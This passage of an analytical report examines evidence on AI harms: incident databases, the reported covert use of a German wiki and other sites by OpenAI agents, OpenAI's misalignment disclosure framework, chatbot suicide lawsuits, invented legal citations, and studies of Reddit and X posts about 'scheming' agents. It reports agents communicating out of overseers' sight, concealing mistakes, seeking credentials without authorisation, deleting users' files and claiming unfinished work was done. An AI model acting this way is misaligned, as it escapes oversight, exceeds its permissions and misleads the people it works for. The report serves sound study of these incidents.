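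Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from people demanding action. In one case, someone circulated fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school. The articles described what the parents, school, police and local council each did, although the police had recovered none of the images.

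Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users do. Microsoft launched a formal investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation, but it responded to Tay's users with the blog post.

These comparisons rest on small numbers, since 33% of 48 incidents is 16. A company may also have compensated someone privately, which no article would record. The number of articles on an incident is also not a reliable measure of public interest. One prolific contributor told the researchers that he or she stopped adding articles when new ones contained nothing new, or when time ran out.

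### The DseWiki discovery

The AI Incident Database's entry on the takeover of the German programming wiki DseWiki, *Incident 1668*, is labelled "Responded". It summarises two replies that OpenAI gave to Reuters before the company had publicly confirmed anything. Richards and colleagues found the same kind of comments to journalists in the earlier data.

The software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts by the agents to 24 May 2026. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. The moderator had detected the activity within ten days, but more than three months passed before anyone outside OpenAI publicly attributed it to the company's agents. The site was an unlikely place to look, since it had received about 20 edits in the previous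 decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

In late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. With two colleagues, they rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history. They shared their report exclusively with Reuters, whose reporters Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, broke the story on 4 September. The main claims in it rest on very different kinds of evidence:

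| Claim | Evidence in the story | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used the wiki as a message board | More than 15,000 edits | Yes, in the edit history |
| The agents were OpenAI's | User names, server logs and later visits by OpenAI employees | Partly, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
| OpenAI had known for weeks | Two unnamed people | No |
| People inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation | Four unnamed people | No, and OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation |

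The server logs were suggestive but not conclusive, because they pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies.

Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. Seetharaman and Satter attributed the claims about what OpenAI knew to "people familiar with the matter" and did not identify them as employees. Three days later, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described the sources as unnamed OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. A database editor who attached both articles to one entry could easily mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first.

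### OpenAI's account and the report to the European Commission

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond meaningfully because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share the report with it. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had acted in good faith, and that the wiki activity would not have belonged in the report on the Hugging Face attack because the two were unrelated. OpenAI disputed one outside expert's view that some of the edits amounted to attempted hacking.

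OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company said it had treated the activity as misalignment, meaning a system had failed to follow human intentions, and considered it similar to cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

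OpenAI has a point about the lack of a standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company had signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm. A dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. But OpenAI could have disclosed the case without a deadline. Nolan reports that Pat Ryan, a Democratic member of Congress, said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

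European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not tell reporters when the report arrived. If OpenAI filed it before 4 September, a regulator knew about the case before the public did, but if OpenAI filed it later, press coverage may have prompted it. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting law produced any information that journalism had not.

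The Commission has been more specific about another case, known as RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the EU's AI Office knew of the incident but that OpenAI had not formally reported it. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

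### The search for more sites

Within hours of the first Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds were a handful of posts. Much of the material had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company.

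On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six sets of investigators in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. One researcher counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and another investigator found traces on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above 10, and most identified the same core set of sites. OpenAI did not answer directly when asked how many sites its agents had used, but said a broader review had found nothing else "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face".

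These counts may be incomplete because of how the investigators searched. Many of them looked for text, user names or unusual research questions that also appeared on DseWiki. That works well for finding more posts by the same agents, but it would miss agents that left different traces, including other companies' agents. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack see material that the public could not, but it set the terms. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Nolan reports that their review covered roughly one week and allowed only a few days at OpenAI's offices. It left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the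 University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on a company's goodwill for future access. The wiki researchers did not depend on a company in this way, but they could see only what the agents had left in public.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, twelve days after the first Reuters story. It came with six new reports of incidents in which models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorisation, uploaded files to the public internet or communicated between training environments that were meant to be separate.

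*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure process is supposed to work. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI will publish the case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details of any case. Employees who are overruled when they think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says the framework favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

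Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, and that it hoped to inform future standards and regulation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had already told Nolan that a voluntary framework was not enough and that the law should require companies to make such incidents public.

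Without the six reports, this evidence would probably not have reached any database, because at least some of the behaviour took place inside OpenAI's own systems. The reports also came late. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication, although OpenAI may not have noticed it at once. The new deadlines would not necessarily have brought the wiki case to light any sooner, because it involved third parties. Complex cases of that kind generally go on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin give no time limit.

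## Lawsuits and court records

Under a voluntary framework like OpenAI's, the company decides which incidents to publish. In a lawsuit, a court can order the company to hand over internal documents and make its employees testify under oath. Few lawsuits over AI have reached that stage, so most of what the public learns from them comes from the complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's accusations.

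### What a complaint can show

The best-known suits concern people who died after long conversations with a chatbot. Megan Garcia filed the first in October 2024 against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she alleged that the service had drawn him into a harmful emotional dependency.

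In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died the following April. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself. They also allege that it isolated him from the people close to him, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

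The allegations in a complaint are untested when the plaintiff files it. The lawyer needs a reasonable basis for each one but does not have to mention facts that help the other side. American law generally protects the parties from defamation claims over what they write in a complaint, and it gives similar protection to newspapers that report the contents accurately, so lawsuits are a convenient source for news stories. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three suits in an October press release that opened with a bereaved parent's words and linked to the complaints. Any number of articles based on those documents would still give only one side's account.

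In chatbot suits, the plaintiff can quote the product's exact output, which is an advantage over most product cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by the University of Minnesota's law journals, reproduces a farewell message that ChatGPT generated at around 4 a.m. on the day Zane Shamblin, 23, died. If the log is authentic, it shows what the chatbot wrote at that moment, but not what the rest of the conversation contained or why he died.

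Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading" of the chats showed it had not caused his death. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts he had years before he first used it. Both sides may be describing the same log accurately, since a chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and still contribute to his death through other messages. Outsiders cannot compare the excerpts with the full transcripts, because OpenAI gave those to the court under seal.

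### What the later stages add

A defendant's first response is often a motion to dismiss. At this stage the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, but she made no finding about what had happened to Garcia's son. She also said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. That ruling is narrower than Bloomberg Law's summary, which says she rejected the argument that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protected the output.

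A successful motion to dismiss doesn't establish the facts either. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A dismissal on those grounds would not show that the conversations were harmless.

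The most valuable evidence usually comes from discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. In a chatbot case, discovery could reveal what safety tests the company ran, what its staff knew, and how many other users had similar conversations. That last number would fill part of the gap in exposure data. But judges often seal such material to protect privacy or trade secrets, so the public may see only what a lawyer quotes in a later motion or at trial.

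In the Raine case, a dispute over procedure delayed this stage. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to bring twelve California suits against OpenAI under one judge (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He paused all twelve until a coordinating trial judge was in place and barred discovery motions in the meantime. OpenAI supported the coordination, but the Raines, whose suit was the oldest of the twelve, opposed it.

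A trial would add cross-examination and a verdict. In a civil case, the jury decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than scientists normally use for a causal claim. The verdict would apply to one person and one version of a product. By early December 2026, no lawsuit over a death allegedly linked to a chatbot had publicly reached a verdict.

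Garcia's case ended earlier, with a settlement that the parties announced on 7 January 2026 without disclosing its terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid legal costs, publicity or the release of internal documents, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Nearly two years after Sewell Setzer's death, the public had a detailed accusation and a ruling that it could go forward, but no finding on whether it was true. Even a settlement can be slow to reach the public record. Tech Justice Law still listed the case as active in an update of 18 February.

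### Which harms reach court

A plaintiff usually needs damages large enough to justify the cost of suing, a defendant to name, a willing lawyer and a legal claim that fits the facts. If the plaintiff has agreed to an arbitration clause, the dispute may go to a private arbitrator instead, which usually leaves no public decision.

A death satisfies the first condition. Five of the eight cases in the coordination petition involved wrongful death claims for people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Deaths make up far less than five-eighths of the harm chatbots do, so this is a clear case of severity skew. Someone who spent three distressing weeks believing a chatbot's conspiracy theory and then recovered would struggle to find a lawyer.

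The second condition excludes many victims of scams and deepfakes, because they do not know who harmed them. It also excludes rejected loan applicants who never learn that a model was involved.

It was unclear at first whether lawsuits over chatbot harms could succeed, because courts had not decided whether a chatbot counts as a product. Plaintiffs have relied on existing law, including negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. Tyson & Mendes describe Raine as apparently the first case to test whether a generative AI chatbot can count as a consumer product that caused injury, although Garcia had brought similar claims ten months earlier. Her suit survived a motion to dismiss, which probably made later suits easier to bring. If so, some of the growth in lawsuits is due to better legal prospects and would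 have occurred even if chatbots had become no more harmful.

Newer suits take the same approach to other kinds of death. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The number of suits also depends heavily on a few lawyers. Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, brought the Garcia case and then seven of the twelve coordinated suits. The seven have nearly consecutive case numbers in two courts, a sign that the lawyers filed them together. A chart of lawsuits by month would therefore show a jump in November 2025, when the suits were filed, rather than when the harms occurred.

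Lawsuits against OpenAI jumped again in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen complaints against the company in two days. Eight came from state attorneys general who shared counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages, so an analyst should not treat them as eight independent investigations. Some of the complaints' content was already public, since the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face.

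The state suits cover a wider range of harms than suits by individuals. An attorney general does not need a client with a large loss, while few individuals could afford to sue over bad tax advice from a chatbot. Bernard and Hendrix found allegations in the state suits about poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data, as well as about suicide and violence.

Because arbitration is private, no one knows how many disputes arbitration clauses keep out of court. Companies cannot always enforce these clauses. Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

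### Why trials are not a sample of disputes

Selection continues after a plaintiff has sued. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that go to trial differ systematically from those that settle. In a simplified form of their model, a trial happens only if

P₁ − P₂ > (C₁ + C₂) / J

where P₁ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, P₂ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C₁ and C₂ are what a trial would cost each side beyond the cost of settling, and J is the expected award.

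Suppose that $10 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If the family puts its chance of winning at 90% and the company puts it at 85%, the family should accept anything above $8 million and the company should pay up to $9.5 million, so they can settle. If the estimates are 60% and 30%, the family wants at least $5 million and the company will pay no more than $4 million, so they go to trial. With these invented figures, a trial happens only if the family's estimate exceeds the company's by more than 20 percentage points.

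Such large differences are most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence clearly favours one side, both sides can usually see it, and they settle or the plaintiff gives up. Priest and Klein concluded that if both sides had equal stakes and estimated their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whether most of the underlying claims were strong or weak.

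In the chatbot suits, a family has one case at stake, but a loss for OpenAI could encourage hundreds of others. Given these unequal stakes, the model predicts that the company will settle the cases it expects to lose and try those it expects to win. A run of verdicts for AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots rarely contribute to deaths, because the strongest claims may have ended in confidential settlements.

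The prediction of a 50% win rate has not held up as a general rule. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that almost any win rate is possible when one side has information the other lacks, as an AI company does before discovery. A risk assessor therefore cannot use the share of trials that plaintiffs win to estimate how often AI is at fault, but can use a trial record to learn how one harm came about.

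### How often incidents lead to legal action

Most recorded incidents never lead to a lawsuit. For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), researchers at the University of Waterloo analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC collection. Only a few had led to legal action or corrective measures. The share is probably even lower among all AI harms, because lawsuits often bring harms to the attention of databases.

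The larger study *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify the responses reported in 6,893 of 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Roughly four in five of the classified entries included a response from at least one of four categories that the researchers had added to an existing scheme. One of these categories covers legal and regulatory action, but another includes denial by the company, so the figure does not mean that four in five incidents led to court. Each entry also rests on a single news article, and Popchanovska and colleagues caution that a report of a lawsuit does not show that the lawsuit had any effect.

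### Citations invented by AI

Courts have documented fake case citations generated by chatbots far more thoroughly than any other AI harm. When a lawyer or a self-represented litigant relies on an invented case, the harm happens in the court's own files. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of such cases (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

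Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of these decisions since April 2025. It held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin finds cases for *AI Hallucination Cases* through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. For a case to be included, a court or tribunal must have found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and must have discussed the matter in more than a passing reference. He makes some exceptions for cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, which makes this record stronger than a collection of complaints.

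The database still has some of the faults of other databases. In a copy from December 2025, ten of the 50 most recent entries credit the same contributor, Jesse Schaefer. Two entries from a Michigan appeals court, *Groux v. CSL* and *Patrick Joseph Groulx v CSL Limited*, have the same date and outcome and appear to describe one appeal. The first lists the party at fault as self-represented, and the second lists a lawyer.

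The legal-data company Vaquill AI (2026) analysed the file in October 2026, when it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Robert reports that coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court records are more accessible, so the high American count is not evidence that American lawyers are unusually careless. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries involved a professional sanction. The tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587, which makes the data nearly useless for comparing AI products.

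Counts for the same country can differ widely depending on which cases are included. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). One involved a police officer who had used Microsoft's Copilot to write an emotional victim statement, which is a misuse of AI but not an invented citation. The barrister Matthew Lee's list had reached 100 cases by October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

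### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

The number of cases grew very rapidly in 2025 (Social Science Space, 2026) and then began to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The latest drop is partly due to timing. On 23 November the fourth quarter was only a little more than half over, and at the same pace the quarter would end with about 200 cases. Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were earlier decisions.

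Even so, the decline from the first quarter to the third may well be real, because lawyers now have more reason to look for fake citations, which should push the count up. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that judges have begun to admonish lawyers who fail to spot fake citations in an opponent's filing, and in at least two cases have refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had not pointed them out. The main alternative explanation for the decline is that judges have grown used to the problem and now disregard a fake case without discussing it, which would keep the decision out of the database.

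Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal-software company Clio, gives a rough rate of one in 42,000, based on about 955 documented cases among some 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. Those 40 million include a great many cases in which nobody used AI or filed a legal argument. The risk per AI-assisted brief must therefore be higher, but nobody knows how many such briefs there are.

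### Why courts catch what workplaces miss

An employee who asks a chatbot for supporting sources can receive invented ones, just as a lawyer can. The lawyer's mistake is much more likely to become public because of the six filters between a harm and a database.

| Filter | Invented case in a court filing | Invented source in an internal report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The opponent and the judge can look up the case | A colleague has to decide to check |
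| Attribution to AI | The judge can demand an explanation or infer AI use | It may pass for an ordinary mistake |
| Recording | The court keeps the filing | Someone may correct or delete the file |
| Disclosure | The judge writes a public decision | The employer has no reason to publish it |
| Capture | Charlotin and his contributors search for it | Nobody is looking for it |
| Scope | It fits a database built for the purpose | General databases usually exclude errors that cause no clear harm |

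Fake cases in court filings are exposed mainly because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them: finding one can damage the other side's credibility. Employees do not normally have this incentive to check a colleague's footnotes. The thousands of court decisions about AI errors therefore do not show that lawyers misuse AI more than accountants, consultants or civil servants do.

Judges' decisions get less of this scrutiny, since no opponent files a reply to them. In August 2026 an outside organisation audited decisions of Canada's Federal Court and found dozens of inaccurate citations (Mach, 2026, *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). The errors had stayed in the published decisions until someone checked. The chief justice promised to review the flagged decisions. The audit's total can't be treated as a count of AI mistakes, because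 people made citation errors long before chatbots existed.

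## Forum posts and shared chat transcripts

Anyone can complain about a chatbot online without a lawyer, a journalist or a large loss, so forum posts record many harms too small for a court or a newspaper. Nobody checks the posts before they appear, and there are far too many for people to read. In 2026 two research teams used language models to sort millions of them. One team studied Reddit, which consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, and the other studied X, formerly Twitter.

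### How the Reddit study chose its posts

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for posts from January 2025 to June 2026 about AI harm. All five authors did the work at Google, Rowe as a student researcher. They first labelled a small set of posts by hand to settle what counted as harm. Their definition includes harm that has happened, and hypothetical harm if the writer expresses anxiety, dread or distress about it. Many posts that fit this definition would not count as AI incidents, because no event had taken place.

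The researchers then wrote instructions for recognising such posts and gave them to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. They ran it on a sample from all active subreddits in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of harm posts. From these they collected 5.7 million posts covering the full 18 months. Gemini classed 575,000 of them, about one in ten, as describing AI harm. That is not the rate for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers chose subreddits with a high share of such posts. They also left out all comments, so the data exclude victims' accounts of harm in replies to other people's posts.

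Gemini next summarised each harm post, listed the concepts in it and merged similar concepts. It arranged the 20,000 most common concepts into a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories, then assigned each post to one or more of them. The computing cost about $3,500, so other researchers could afford to repeat this regularly.

### What the filter's error rates mean

To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts that Gemini had accepted as describing AI harm and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 35 did describe harm, a precision of 0.70. One of the rejected posts also described harm, so the filter had accepted 35 of the 36 harm posts in the sample, a recall of 0.97.

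The precision applies to the full dataset of 575,000 accepted posts. If it is 70%, about 402,500 of them describe AI harm and about 172,500 do not.

The recall does not carry over in the same way. The test contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, but the full dataset contained about nine rejected posts for each accepted one. If the filter wrongly rejected one in 50 of those 5.1 million posts, it missed about 102,500 harm posts. Its recall on the real mix would then be

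402,500 / (402,500 + 102,500) ≈ 0.80

On this estimate, the filter missed one harm post in five, and the 1,000 subreddits contained about 505,000 harm posts. That total is fairly close to 575,000 because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. However, the estimate of missed posts depends on a single error in a sample of 50. That result is statistically compatible with a true error rate from about 0.05% to 11%, or roughly 3,000 to more than half a million missed posts.

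Rowe and colleagues chose a permissive filter to avoid losing unusual descriptions of harm, and expected the later sorting to remove irrelevant posts. Two people checked the sorting on 60 posts and judged 89% of the category labels correct, although they had agreed with each other only 72% of the time before discussing their differences. The published shares use all 575,000 posts as the denominator, so if the sorting did remove the irrelevant posts, each category's share of the genuine harm posts would be higher than published.

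### What Reddit users complained about

| Category | Posts | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 260,000 | 45% | Minor annoyances (99,000) |
| Errors and fabrications | 94,000 | 16% | Failure to follow instructions (32,000) |
| Psychological distress | 82,000 | 14% | Anxiety about AI (41,000) |
| Technical failures | 80,000 | 14% | Software bugs and crashes (38,000) |
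| Platform governance | 78,000 | 14% | Overzealous content moderation (25,000) |
| Privacy | 74,000 | 13% | Exposure of personal information (36,000) |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,000 | 12% | Treatment of gig workers (34,000) |
| Financial harm | 65,000 | 11% | Job loss (24,000) |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 51,000 | 9% | Smart-device malfunctions (23,000) |
| Misleading content | 45,000 | 8% | Deepfakes (15,000) |
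| Cybersecurity | 14,000 | 2% | Attacks through hidden or hostile instructions (3,500) |
| Copyright | 9,000 | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles (6,000) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can belong to several categories. This also explains much of frustration's 45% share, since people who describe some other harm are usually frustrated too. Most of the minor annoyances would not count as harm under the AI Incident Database's rules.

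Half of the posts about psychological distress concern anxiety about AI, including fear of losing a career to it. Only 5,393 posts, or 0.9% of the total, fall into the subcategory for severe mental health crises and self-harm. Lawsuits overrepresent deaths, while Reddit underrepresents them because people who have died cannot post.

The mix of harms in the Reddit posts also differs from that in the news. Political disinformation accounts for 0.4% of the posts, while misinformation appeared in 15% to 22% of the news articles on AI that Allaham and colleagues studied in six countries. Misinformation is a broader category, but users also seem to write mainly about what happens to them. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the writer. Gig workers' complaints about unpredictable pay and automated penalties outnumber posts about demographic discrimination by six to one.

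Gemini also labelled each harm high, moderate or low, based on how severe the writer seemed to consider it. The researchers checked eight of these labels and found all eight correct, but they published no breakdown for the full dataset. The nearest available figure is the 17% of posts classed as minor annoyances, which gives little indication of how the other 83% divide between moderate and serious harm.

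### Harms that the expert taxonomy missed

Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository to see what the posts added. The taxonomy fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Individuals can rarely trace such large-scale effects to a product they use.

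The researchers list four harms they consider absent from the MIT taxonomy: unfair algorithmic treatment of gig workers, the use of people's data for training without their consent, extra work caused by adopting AI too early, and grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion. The gig work and training data harms differ from existing MIT categories mainly in detail, since the researchers' own comparison table matches both to MIT subdomains such as declining job quality and the devaluation of human effort. Grief over a lost companion is a stronger example of a missing harm, because they found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

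The posts also show that users can be unsure whether AI was involved. One job applicant spent nearly an hour recording interview answers, received a rejection within five minutes and concluded that software had made the decision. A data labeller with ADHD lost access to an account and suspected that an AI tool had mistaken eye movements for cheating. Both may be right, but neither could see the system, so these harms passed the attribution filter, one of the six, on a guess.

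Outsiders will find such claims hard to follow up. To protect the writers, Rowe and colleagues paraphrased every quotation, and their public dataset will contain summaries instead of the original posts. Of 100 summaries checked, 93 described a harm that was in the post.

Google's role also calls for some caution, because a Google model decided which posts described harm, including posts about Google's own products, and the published quotations leave out most product names. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, and other researchers can use the published prompts to repeat the work with a different model. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their jobs steered them towards harms that better design could reduce, and that labour economists, for example, might have emphasised others.

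### Changes on Reddit over time

Forum posts are particularly useful for showing when something happened. In a set of 8,477 posts about grief over AI companions, posting jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model to which many users were attached. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o but retired it permanently in February 2026, and posting jumped again. The reaction was visible within days. The number of posts does not measure how many people were grieving, because one person can post many times. More than half of the posts came from three subreddits.

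Complaints about AI agents' privacy and security rose steeply in early 2026, as more people let agents act on their computers. Some users reported that an agent had deleted files without permission or had said a job was finished when it was not. Posts about exaggerated claims for AI made up a steadily growing share of the total, and many came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use it.

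The total number of harm posts also grew over the 18 months, but the choice of subreddits probably exaggerates this growth. The researchers selected forums by their share of harm posts in the last two months of the period. A forum with many harm posts in early 2025 but few by 2026 would be missing, while one founded in 2026 could add posts only to the later months. Rowe and colleagues also tracked each subject as a share of all harm posts, which removes the effect of overall growth. This does not fully correct the bias for subjects such as AI agents, which may have gained their own new forums.

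### How the X study found 698 incidents

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for a narrower set of behaviours and asked for more evidence. This is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience study that the OECD stored as a single incident.

They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the intentions of an AI system's user or developer. The term "scheming-related" is much wider, covering behaviour that resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help researchers understand it. Either disobedience or concealment is enough, so an agent that openly deletes files it was told to keep counts. Press reports often left out this distinction. Common Dreams, for example, told readers that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue".

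The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, such as "lie", "delete" or "yikes", and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, then read each remaining post, including any images, and scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers counted the 895 posts that scored at least 5 as credible reports.

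Many of the 895 posts described the same events, and 112 of them were about one case in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails. Software merged posts with similar wording, and then posts that linked the same product to the same type of action within 60 days. A final review of the larger groups corrected some mistakes and left 698 incidents.

Some duplicates remained. The review counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although the appendix describes two of them as later reports of events already among the five and another as a round-up of several companies' agents. One of the Replit events happened in July 2025, before the study period began. The study's timeline therefore shows when people posted, which can be months after the harm.

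### What the scores mean

| Score | Evidence required, in brief | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour or open to some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant disobedience or concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or showing both | 1 |
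| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert scheming | 0 |

The scale combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so even a perfectly documented minor case will usually score no more than 6. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents have the lowest qualifying score. The researchers would have counted 182 incidents if they had set the minimum score at 6, and only 30 if they had set it at 7.

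The researchers had two experts score 52 posts and compared Claude's judgement with theirs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts reached 0.70 with each other. Claude reached 0.77 with their consensus, the best result of nine models, so it ranks posts about as well as an expert does.

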